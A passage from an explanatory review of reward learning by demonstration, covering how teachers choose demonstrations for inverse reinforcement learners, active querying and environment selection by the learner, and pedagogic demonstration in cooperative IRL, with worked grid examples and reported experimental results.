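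Mistakes in a rare situation may have little effect on average performance. On the six-cell grid, a learner with weights of (−1, −2) makes a mistake only at the top right, where it loses 1.31. With one episode in five starting there, the average loss is 0.26. If only one in 1,000 did, the average loss would be 0.0013, and a planner who wanted a low policy loss could reasonably stop before the learner had seen a demonstration from that start. The unlimited gap between chosen and random demonstrations therefore applies to learning the full set of compatible rewards. For policy loss, the rare situations that matter are those where mistakes cause very large losses, or those that become common once the learner is in use.

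Changing the environment can make rare inequalities common. In a given environment, some inequalities may be unobtainable however long the learner watches (p = 0). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to a teacher who can demonstrate in several environments that share one reward. Its algorithm, HSCOT, first picks environments greedily until the chosen ones can supply every inequality available in any environment. It then picks demonstrations within those environments in the same way.

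They tested HSCOT on 50 random 6×6 grids and 50 layouts of a navigation task with lava, holding out ten of each for testing. They compared it with a teacher that spread the same number of demonstrations at random over the available environments. HSCOT covered every inequality and the random teacher covered only a small fraction, but this is partly by design, because HSCOT continues until its coverage is complete. The results on the held-out layouts are better evidence, since the teacher did not know those layouts. On them, the learner taught by HSCOT had no policy loss on the grids and almost none in the lava task, while the randomly taught learner had higher policy loss in both. HSCOT's demonstrations came from an average of 4.3 environments on the grids and 5.5 in the lava task.

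The teacher could also give other feedback, such as comparisons that say which of two trajectories is better. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards the most, because each one compares the expert's choices with many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it further, because they can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best. Larian and colleagues assumed that all feedback was free of errors, as Brown and Niekum did. Errors would matter more here than with random demonstrations, because a small teaching set contains little other evidence to contradict them.

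## Fitting the demonstrations to the learner

Which teaching set is minimal depends on the learner. On the six-cell grid, one trajectory from the top right is enough for a learner that discards every reward the demonstration contradicts. A Bayesian learner with β set to 1 that starts out 50% confident that grey cells carry a penalty needs three such trajectories to become more than 99% confident. It would need five if it started at 1%. Brown and Niekum's set-cover method chooses the whole set in advance, so it cannot adjust the demonstrations if the learner differs from the one it assumes.

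### Choosing the next demonstration from the learner's current policy

A driving instructor who sees that a pupil can't park will demonstrate parking next. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. In each round, the teacher observes the learner's policy and gives one demonstration, and the learner then adjusts its weights:

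new w = w + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π, s))

Here ξ is the demonstration, s is its starting state, π is the learner's current policy and η is the step size. The update compares the demonstration's feature totals, μ(ξ), with the learner's feature expectations from the same start, μ(π, s). If the demonstration crosses less grass than the learner would, the weight on grass falls.

An "omniscient" teacher knows the learner's weights, step size and update rule. This teacher also has target weights w′, under which the learner would earn almost as much as the teacher does. The teacher works out where each available demonstration would move the learner, and picks the start and trajectory that minimise

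‖w + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π, s)) − w′‖

which is the distance to the target after the update. The trajectory must be one that the teacher's own policy could produce.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this teacher brings the policy loss below ε with a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). If each demonstration halved the distance to the target, ten would reduce it a thousandfold. With random demonstrations, the error in a weight shrinks only as 1/√n, so reducing it a thousandfold requires multiplying the number of demonstrations by a million.

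The guarantee applies only if, in every round, some available demonstration pushes the weights almost straight towards the target. The permitted deviation shrinks as ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable loss, so halving ε makes the permitted deviation 16 times smaller. In a fixed environment with a limited stock of demonstrations, the guarantee will stop applying once ε is small enough.

A "black-box" teacher doesn't know the learner's weights or update rule. It estimates the learner's policy by testing the learner, then picks the demonstration with the largest gap between its reward and the reward the learner would earn from the same starting state. It still has to know the true reward.

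Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers in a simulator with 40 short stretches of road. The learner could already avoid cars and stones, but it had to learn to avoid grass, keep away from pedestrians and stay out of a reserved lane. It reached the target much faster with either teacher than with demonstrations in random order. The paper reports the difference only as learning curves, so it gives no ratio to compare with Cakmak and Lopes's. The black-box teacher also had to run 200 tests after every five demonstrations, five from each of the 40 starting points.

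Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, give a rule for choosing demonstrations that needs neither the true reward nor the learner's update rule. The teacher picks the demonstration with the largest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's. The paper proves the same log(1/ε) rate for this rule, again with conditions on the available demonstrations.

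The two practical rules can conflict. Suppose a learner on the six-cell grid ignores colour and chooses with β = 1, and the teacher can show the best route from each start.

| Start | Probability ratio | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Bottom right | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Bottom middle | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Grey cell | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Bottom left | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The black-box teacher would start with a demonstration from the bottom right, where the learner currently loses the most reward. That demonstration leaves weights such as (−1, −2) possible, so the teacher would probably need one from the top right later. A teacher using the probability ratio would start at the top right. The ratio also shows that a demonstration from the bottom left is useless, even though the learner's occasional slips create a reward gap of 1.3 there.

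In a similar driving simulator, the ratio rule did better than both random order and the precomputed set-cover demonstrations, and about as well as the black-box rule. Yengera and colleagues also found that the rule worked for a learner that clones the teacher's policy.

### Learners that see different features

A human driver may care about things that a car's sensors do not detect. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that demonstrating the best behaviour can teach the learner poorly in such cases. Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the agent must move left or right at every step. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell.

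The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. To this learner, going left and alternating between the first two cells looks identical, but it earns −0.75. The teacher can't control which policy the learner adopts. A safer demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. It earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image earns −0.25 rather than −0.75.

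Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk, ρ. After scaling the true weights to length 1, ρ is the length of the part that the learner cannot see. In the five-cell example it is 1, the maximum. It would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could recognise the leftmost one too. The difference in true reward between teacher and learner is then less than

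ε/σ + ρD

where ε limits the mismatch in the features that the learner sees, σ allows for how much its view shrinks differences between policies, and D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but not ρ.

The remedy is to teach the learner more features, for example by adding a sensor to a car or telling a person what to look for. In 100 random grids with 100 true features, Haug and colleagues compared ways of choosing which of 70 available features to teach. Picking the feature that most reduced the teaching risk, ρ, worked much better than picking at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate, which takes far longer and requires knowing the learner's algorithm. The bound is conservative, since many learners did well despite a high teaching risk, especially when there was little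 discounting and a learner could travel to any good cell it recognised without losing much reward.

### Learners with preferences of their own

A learner may understand a demonstration and still be unwilling or unable to copy it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot demonstrating roast chicken to a vegetarian. In the paper's experiments, a star is worth 1.0, a plus 0.9 and a dot 0.2, and some learners avoid markers that lie near the stars. The best policy goes to a star and stays there. A learner that can't do this copies it as closely as its preferences allow, and may collect very little reward.

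A teacher who knows about the preference can demonstrate the plus instead. When the learner had no preferences, it earned about 8.0 with either teacher. When it avoided markers close to the stars, it earned 0.01 with a teacher who ignored the preference and 7.20 with one who accounted for it. With the most restrictive preferences, it earned 0.00 and 1.30 respectively.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences needs feedback. Tschiatschek and colleagues let the teacher watch what the learner did after each lesson and revise the next one. Two methods of this kind soon did almost as well as a teacher who knew the preferences fully. A cautious teacher who assumed the learner had every possible preference did worse.

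This kind of teaching improves the learner's behaviour but not necessarily its estimate of the reward. A learner that has only seen the teacher collect pluses may keep collecting them after someone removes the markers around the stars.

### Teaching two learners at once

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, ask when one set of demonstrations can teach a whole class. In their example, two learners face the same junction. A short route leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A long route leads to a second junction, where turning right leads to a place that gives a reward of 2 per step.

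The long route always works for learner A but often fails for learner B, leaving B where it was. Suppose γ is 0.9 and B succeeds 5% of the time. The long route is then worth 16.2 to A and 5.6 to B, while the short route is worth 9 to both, so A should take the long route and B the short one.

| Shown at the first junction | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | Learns the right policy | Infers that the far place pays at least 3.2 times as much as the near one |
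| Short route | Infers that the far place pays at most 1.1 times as much | Learns the right policy |
| Nothing | Has no reason to prefer either route | Has no reason to prefer either route |

Lopes and Melo prove that a common set of demonstrations can teach both learners only if the target reward gives them the same optimal policy. Extra examples do not help here, although they do in some classification problems with mixed classes. The result depends on each learner assuming that the demonstrator faces its own dynamics, meaning the learner's. If B knew that the long route was reliable for the demonstrator, it would not have to overestimate the reward.

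Their algorithm gives the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone and gives the remaining demonstrations to learners individually. In four small tests with two learners each, it taught both without any loss. It needed 30% fewer demonstrations than individual teaching in random problems, 11% fewer in a tooth-brushing task, and no fewer in the other two tests. Treating the whole class as copies of one learner lost between 1% and 50% of the achievable value.

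### People inferring a robot's reward

People who work with a robot need to predict its behaviour, and they often infer its priorities from what they see it do. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) choose demonstrations that contradict what a person probably expects. Suppose that a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. An observer may conclude that it would also take four. If the penalty is 1 for each step and 3 for mud, the robot would go through the mud rather than take four extra steps, so it would be useful to show the observer this case next.

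Brown and Niekum derive their inequalities only from routes that depart from the robot's policy by one action. Some of these routes make little sense to a person, such as one that avoids the mud at first and crosses it later. Lee and colleagues instead sample reward weights that fit what the person might believe and plan the best route for each. They compare these routes with the robot's own, pick the demonstration that rules out the most weights, update their model of the person and repeat.

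They tested this on 216 people, excluding four as outliers. Each person watched 17 demonstrations across three simple games and predicted the robot's path in 18 new layouts. The four groups saw demonstrations that differed in whether they used this method or single-action changes, and in whether they introduced the reward features gradually. All four sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards equally, so an ideal learner would have learned the same from each.

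| Test layouts | Expected alternatives | Single-action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% correct | 90% correct |
| Hard | 44% correct | 37% correct |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the overall difference was not, and people found the new method more tiring. The loss on easy layouts came from people who had not been introduced to the features gradually. They got 75% right, compared with 91% for those who had, perhaps because the early demonstrations were too surprising for them to absorb.

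A teacher can also test people while teaching them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) represents a person's beliefs as a set of candidate reward weights, updates it after each demonstration and test, and picks demonstrations that address gaps in the person's understanding. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that fitting demonstrations to a user's beliefs reduced policy loss, but leaves studies with people to future work.

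Narayan varied the tests instead of the demonstrations. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of two robots and received feedback on their answers. In the tests, 14 people predicted the robot's path, another 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning, and the other 12 had to explain and correct a wrong path. Narayan took the wrong paths from common mistakes in an earlier study. Thirty participants returned for a final test 24 to 36 hours later.

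The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions, either immediately (p = 0.53) or at the final test (p = 0.87). People who gave explanations or corrected errors improved slightly between the two tests, while the others got slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). With 8 to 12 people per group at the final test, the study could have missed a useful effect.

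The explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs, which is consistent with inverse reinforcement learning, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The 15 also predicted the robot's path better than most of the others, although the comparison groups had at most four members each.

### Which savings survive a wrong model of the learner

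Savings that depend on the learner's exact update rule are easily lost. Yengera and colleagues tested the omniscient teacher on a learner with a non-linear reward function, whose behaviour does not always improve as its weights move closer to the target. The omniscient teacher did poorly, but the ratio rule, which uses only the learner's policy, still worked well. The ratio rule also worked with out-of-date information. Testing the learner once every 40 demonstrations was about as good as testing it after every one.

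Adaptive teaching can do worse than random order if the learner can't represent the task. Kamalaruban and colleagues made the reserved lane worth +1, but −5 when police were present. A learner with a linear reward function couldn't learn this combination. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating it and neglected everything else, because the reward gap there stayed large. The problem disappeared when the learner could represent non-linear rewards. A teacher could also guard against it by moving on when tests show no progress.

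Choosing demonstrations for people can lose all its benefit if the teacher assumes that they infer perfectly. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people how a simulated car drives, then asked them to pick out its behaviour in six new situations. They analysed the answers of 242 people who passed an attention check. For an ideal learner, who can tell the best trajectory from a slightly worse one, a single example ruled out every other candidate reward. People who saw only that example seemed to do worse than people who saw eight random ones.

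The best alternative model assumed that people can't distinguish trajectories that look alike. Demonstrations chosen with it worked significantly better than the single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than random ones (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues noticed that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, expected it always to merge in front. When they added examples to cover each type of manoeuvre, the chosen demonstrations were significantly better than random ones, but only just (p = 0.049, without correcting for multiple comparisons). Performance correlated strongly with coverage of the relevant manoeuvres (r = 0.83) and hardly at all with the number of examples (r = 0.03).

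## Letting the learner choose what to see demonstrated

The teachers described so far knew the true reward or the best policy, and had a method for choosing which demonstrations to give. Most people who can do a task have no such method. The learner can instead choose the starting state for each demonstration, based on the ones it has already seen. Researchers call this active inverse reinforcement learning.

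### Three rules for choosing a question

Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano proposed the oldest rule in 2009: ask about the state where the expert's behaviour is most uncertain. Under a 2017 rule by Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum, the learner asks for the demonstration that it expects to change its beliefs the most. A 2018 rule by Daniel Brown, Cui and Niekum depends on plausible loss. For each starting state, the learner calculates how much its current policy would lose under each reward that it still believes possible. It takes the 95th percentile of these losses and asks about the state where that figure is highest. (The same figure can also help it decide when to stop.)

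The table shows the three rules applied to the six-cell grid. The learner assigns a 50% chance to each of "costly grey" and "colour-blind", β is 1, and each answer is a single action. The uncertainty is the entropy of the expert's next action, which is at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Cell | Uncertainty about the action | Expected information | Plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1.38 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
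| Bottom right | 1.34 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 1.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cell | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0 |

The learner plans for the average of the two rewards, so it goes left from the top right, which loses 1.31 if grey is costly. All three rules choose the top right first. But action uncertainty ranks the bottom left above the grey cell, even though an answer from the bottom left would be worthless. Action uncertainty also stays high after the learner has learned what it needs to know. Even when the learner is certain that grey is costly, the uncertainty at the bottom right is still 1.29 because the expert is noisy, so under this rule the learner would keep asking there.

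Brown and Niekum compared the three rules in 2019 on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. Each query produced an error-free trajectory of 20 steps. For comparison, they also tested random queries and demonstrations that their set-cover method, SCOT, chose using the true reward. The SCOT demonstrations approximate the best queries a learner could make. The three rules did about equally well at first. As the number of queries grew, action uncertainty did no better than random queries, while the other two rules did better and plausible loss came close to SCOT.

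*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests why action uncertainty does badly. When several actions are equally good, the expert's choice stays unpredictable however much data the learner has. Such ties are common in grids, where going right and then up is often as good as going up and then right.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ondrej Bajgar and colleagues test an extreme case, a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, so every action there is equally good. When the learner used a 2023 rule that adds up the action uncertainty along a whole trajectory, it asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing. With rules based on expected information, it found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

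Plausible loss can also lead the learner to ask a less useful question when each answer is a single action. Suppose a task has two steps. One action earns 2 and the other −2 at the first step, one earns 10 and the other −10 at the second, and the learner doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting at the first step and choosing wrongly at both loses 22, while starting at the second step and choosing wrongly there loses 20, so the learner asks about the first step. If episodes are equally likely to start at either step, the answer reduces its average loss from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second step would have reduced it to 1. The problem disappears if the expert demonstrates whole trajectories, because a trajectory from the first step shows the right action at both steps.

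### A guarantee for noisy experts

Bajgar and colleagues also give the first guarantee for a learner that queries a noisy expert. The goal is to be at least 1 − δ confident that the learner's policy loses less than ε. In every state, the learner compares its current choice with each alternative action, which may be no better, slightly better, or better by at least (1 − γ)ε. This threshold is strict enough because losing (1 − γ)ε at every step adds up to ε after discounting. The learner then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about these comparisons.

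The proof relies on the fact that the comparisons contain a finite amount of information. As long as the learner is not confident enough in any policy, some query must provide at least a minimum amount of it on average. Dividing the total by the minimum gives a limit on the expected number of queries:

4 ln 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/β))²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. One of the paper's experiments used a 10×10 grid with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 0.25. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, the limit is about 9 trillion queries. In the experiment, about 50 single-action queries were enough. The formula is therefore useless for planning, but it does prove that the learner cannot get stuck as it did in the jail.

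The variant that needed only 50 queries gives more weight to states the learner's policy often visits. Episodes in that experiment could start in only two cells, so much of the grid was irrelevant. Without the weighting, the method did about as well as plausible loss. On an 8×8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, plausible loss roughly matched the new methods.

These rules assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops both assumptions. Its learner has to travel through the environment to find out where actions lead, so it must account for its uncertainty about both the dynamics and the expert.

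### Asking in a different environment

A single environment limits what the learner can find out, however well it chooses its starting states. On the six-cell grid, no demonstration from an error-free expert puts an upper limit on the penalty for grey. If the learner could lengthen the detour, the expert would eventually cut through the grey cell, and that choice would set an upper limit.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert who walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze with lava. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze reveal only that goal. When the learner could choose a new maze for each demonstration, three mazes were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava. Their rule extends plausible loss to whole environments. The learner picks the environment where even its best policy has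 the highest loss, averaged over the rewards it believes possible. If this loss is zero in every available environment, planning for the average reward is optimal in all of them.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how much a learner could gain from choosing its tasks freely. In the paper's model, a person has the same underlying preferences in every task, and each task adds its own known reward. For example, a car may earn a task reward for parking, but the person also wants it to avoid boxing in the neighbours.

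If the learner designs the tasks, it can run a binary search for each state's reward. In each state, the expert can either stay forever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a bonus or penalty for being in the state, and the expert's choice shows whether the state's reward plus this adjustment is above or below zero. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them to within 0.01, and ten to within 0.001. The number of demonstrations grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. It does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration is a full policy, which shows the expert's choice in every state. A single trajectory would show the choice in only one state, so determining the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 would take about 700 trajectories.

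A learner rarely has this much control, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy would lose more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every reward still possible, and plans for the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits the smallest ellipsoid around the other half.

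With d features, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 460, ignoring constants. If the same task keeps coming up, for instance, the learner may never identify the reward, but it also stops making mistakes. Both results assume an expert who never makes a mistake. A single error would send the binary search into the wrong half of the range, and the search would never recover.

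### Measuring what each environment can reveal

In November 2026, Villin and colleagues gave a method for choosing environments that works with a noisy expert. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a list with known dynamics, and the expert gives one or more demonstrations there. The aim is to keep the largest policy loss across environments small. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows β.

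The curvature of the learner's loss again measures the information in demonstrations. It depends on the dynamics, so each environment P has its own matrix, H_P. The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has used so far to get a total, H. The information gain of P is

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

where v is a direction in which the estimated weights could be wrong. The formula compares the information that another round in P would add about v with the information the learner already has about it, and takes the direction where this ratio is highest.

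Suppose the learner has 50 units of information about the weight on grey cells and 2 about the weight on lava. Environment A would add 5 units about grey and 0.1 about lava, while environment B would add 0.5 about grey and 1 about lava. A would add more in total, but its largest gain relative to what the learner already has is 5/50, or 0.1, for grey. B's largest relative gain is 1/2, or 0.5, for lava, so the learner picks B.

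Villin and colleagues prove that the policy loss in an environment P is at most about its gain, g(P), multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment. The learner's policy could therefore be worst in the environment with the highest gain.

The true matrices depend on the true weights, so the learner has to estimate them from its current estimate of the weights, which may be badly wrong at first. The method therefore begins with a round-robin warm-up, in which the learner uses each environment in turn. Once the learner has enough information in every direction the environments can test, its estimated matrices are close enough to the true ones for it to switch to picking the environment with the highest gain.

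If the warm-up takes no more than half of the budget, the policy loss in every environment on the list is with high probability at most of the order of

d\* · d_U / N

ignoring logarithms. Here N is the total number of demonstrations, d\* is the effective dimension, and d_U is the number of independent directions that at least one environment can test. The error falls like 1/N, as it does in a fixed environment, and the number of environments does not appear. A demonstration in one environment also lowers the gain of others that test the same directions, and there are only d_U directions to cover. The corresponding bound for round-robin contains the number of environments instead of d_U, because the learner keeps returning to environments that have little left to reveal.

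The number of environments does affect the length of the warm-up, which is the least realistic part of the theory. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, with 100-step trajectories and β = 0.05. With those settings, meeting the proof's condition for ending the warm-up would take more than a billion demonstrations. The reward also had more unknown weights than there were environments, so the bounds do not predict that active selection would beat round-robin in these experiments.

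The error bound for an environment that is not on the list has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. For example, if every available maze walls off the same cell, no number of demonstrations can reveal that cell's reward. A policy for a new maze where the cell is open may then be wrong, and the only remedy is to add a maze with that cell open to the list.

A wrong temperature also causes an error that more data cannot remove. If the expert acts less randomly than the learner assumes, the learner will overestimate how strong the expert's preferences are. For small mismatches, the bound on this error grows with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

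### Where choosing the environment helped

In the first experiment, Villin and colleagues built sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, choosing between them did not help, and methods that only imitate the expert did about as well as reward learning. Active selection helped most in uneven sets, where some environments were much more distinctive than others. In those sets, the learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the rest. In evenly diverse sets, its choices were almost the same as round-robin, which cycles through the environments in order.

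The table shows the highest policy loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. Each method had 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
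| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uneven sets, active selection reduced the loss by about a third compared with round-robin. Round-robin was hardly better than cloning the expert in a single environment.

The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes on a 7×7 grid. The expert earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the policy loss that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up that took a third of the budget, active selection caught up after about 60 trajectories. It also beat round-robin with only 5 or 20 mazes.

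The warm-up that the proof requires made the results worse. In the uneven sets from the first experiment, a warm-up of one third of the budget raised the final loss by about 15%, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may cover the untested directions by itself in the first few rounds.

Choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations was less reliable. It worked fairly well in the first experiment but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

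About a third of the mazes were unsolvable, with every goal walled off, and the learner often chose these. The model gives the expert a bonus for randomness, so when the expert can't reach a goal and no reachable cell is better than another, it chooses its actions uniformly at random. If one of those cells carried a reward or a penalty, the expert would linger there or avoid it, so random wandering shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid such mazes because they offer little reward, so no policy can do much worse than the best one. The result depends heavily on the model of noise. A person in a maze without a reachable goal might give up or search for a way out, and a learner that assumed random wandering would misread either response.

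The experts in these experiments were simulated, and the learner knew exactly how noisy they were. The largest environment had 49 cells. The reward was linear, with a separate weight for every state and action. The learner also had to solve a planning problem for each environment. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose taking the features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, but they have not tested this.

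## Performing a task and teaching it

In the experiments on choosing environments, the expert was a literal demonstrator, meaning that it just performed the task as well as possible in whichever environment the learner chose. A pedagogic demonstrator chooses its behaviour partly for what the learner will infer from it. An expert that cares how well the learner does afterwards has a reason to do this, because the behaviour that earns the most reward doesn't always reveal the most about the reward function.

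### Paperclips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats reward learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. A robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, because the robot's later actions affect the human's reward.

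In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

A literal human makes two of the more valuable item, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. The robot does best by planning for the average of those values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

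Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Value of these | The robot then makes | Value of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making two staples earns the most immediately, but it leads the robot to overestimate how much the human prefers staples. The human gives up 0.02 immediately by making one of each instead, but the human and robot together earn 4.08 more in total.

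The same comparison shows when this sacrifice is worthwhile. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51 for any θ. One of each is therefore at least as good as two staples when θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as two paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. The human should make one of each when θ is between these limits, which are about 0.446 and 0.554.

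The robot has no reason to change its responses once it expects this behaviour. When the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446), with an average of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best response. The arrangement is also nearly as good as telling the robot the exact value of θ. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 and 0.556).

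Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that literal demonstrations are not always the best ones to give a robot that uses IRL, even though IRL is the robot's best response to a literal human. The proof does not show that the exceptions are common or important. In this example, teaching raises the total for about 11% of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all values, it raises the total from 69 to 69.27, or by 0.4%. The gain is concentrated among people with nearly balanced preferences, which the robot would otherwise infer incorrectly.

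### Teaching a simulated robot where the rewards are

The office example is small enough to solve exactly. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the demonstrator a simpler rule, which is to choose the trajectory ξ that maximises

w · μ(ξ) − c‖μ_w − μ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the trajectory's reward. In the second, μ_w contains the average feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with weights w. The constant c sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to bring the trajectory's feature totals closer to μ_w.

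Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a grid where the reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point. A simulated human started in the middle and steered the robot for the first half of the episode. The robot then inferred the weights, started again from a random cell and acted alone. They repeated this with 500 randomly chosen sets of weights for each number of features.

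In one map, two areas had high rewards. The literal demonstrator went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The pedagogic demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate came much closer to the true reward. The closer estimate is useful for a robot that may start next to the second area.

Across all 500 sets of weights, pedagogic demonstrations led to lower policy loss, more accurate predictions of behaviour and more accurate rewards (p < 0.0001 for each). The advantage in predicting behaviour and inferring rewards was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because one trajectory can't convey ten weights as well as three. But the simulated human knew exactly how the robot would learn, which a real teacher usually doesn't.

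Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator wants to show whether one action is better than another by 1 or by 3. At a temperature of β = 0.1, the robot expects the better action almost every time in both cases, so the demonstrator can't signal the difference. At β = 10, it expects the better action 52% of the time if the gap is 1 and 57% if the gap is 3, and these rates are hard to distinguish. At β = 1, the rates are 73% and 95%, and the demonstrator can easily mix the two actions to come close to either.

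### A model of how people teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would shape their demonstrations to help the robot learn. *Showing versus Doing* models how people might do this, based on earlier research into teaching by example. Someone teaching the idea of an even number could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets fit the idea, but a learner could easily conclude from the first that the rule is "the number 2".

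Ho and colleagues start from an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is simply performing the task. The observer applies Bayes' rule to the trajectory ξ and arrives at a belief in each possible reward, P(R | ξ). The teacher anticipates this inference and chooses trajectories with probability

P_teach(ξ | R) = P(R | ξ)^α / Σ P(R | ξ′)^α

where the sum runs over all the trajectories under consideration. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random. At α = 1, the teacher picks each trajectory in proportion to the belief it would produce. At very high values, the teacher always picks the most convincing one. The formula contains no direct charge for lost reward, so Ho and colleagues consider only trajectories below a maximum length that a literal demonstrator would have at least some small chance of producing.

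They illustrate the model on a grid of three by two cells with two possible goals, X and Y. Two paths lead to each goal in two steps. The first step of one path reveals the goal, while the first step of the other is consistent with both goals. The table lists illustrative probabilities for the four paths and the values calculated from them.

| Path | Literal, goal X | Literal, goal Y | Observer's belief in X | Teacher of X, α = 1 | Teacher of X, α = 10 |
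|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path to X | 45% | 2% | 96% | 48% | 84% |
| Ambiguous path to X | 43% | 10% | 81% | 41% | 16% |
| Ambiguous path to Y | 10% | 43% | 19% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Clear path to Y | 2% | 45% | 4% | 2% | Almost 0% |

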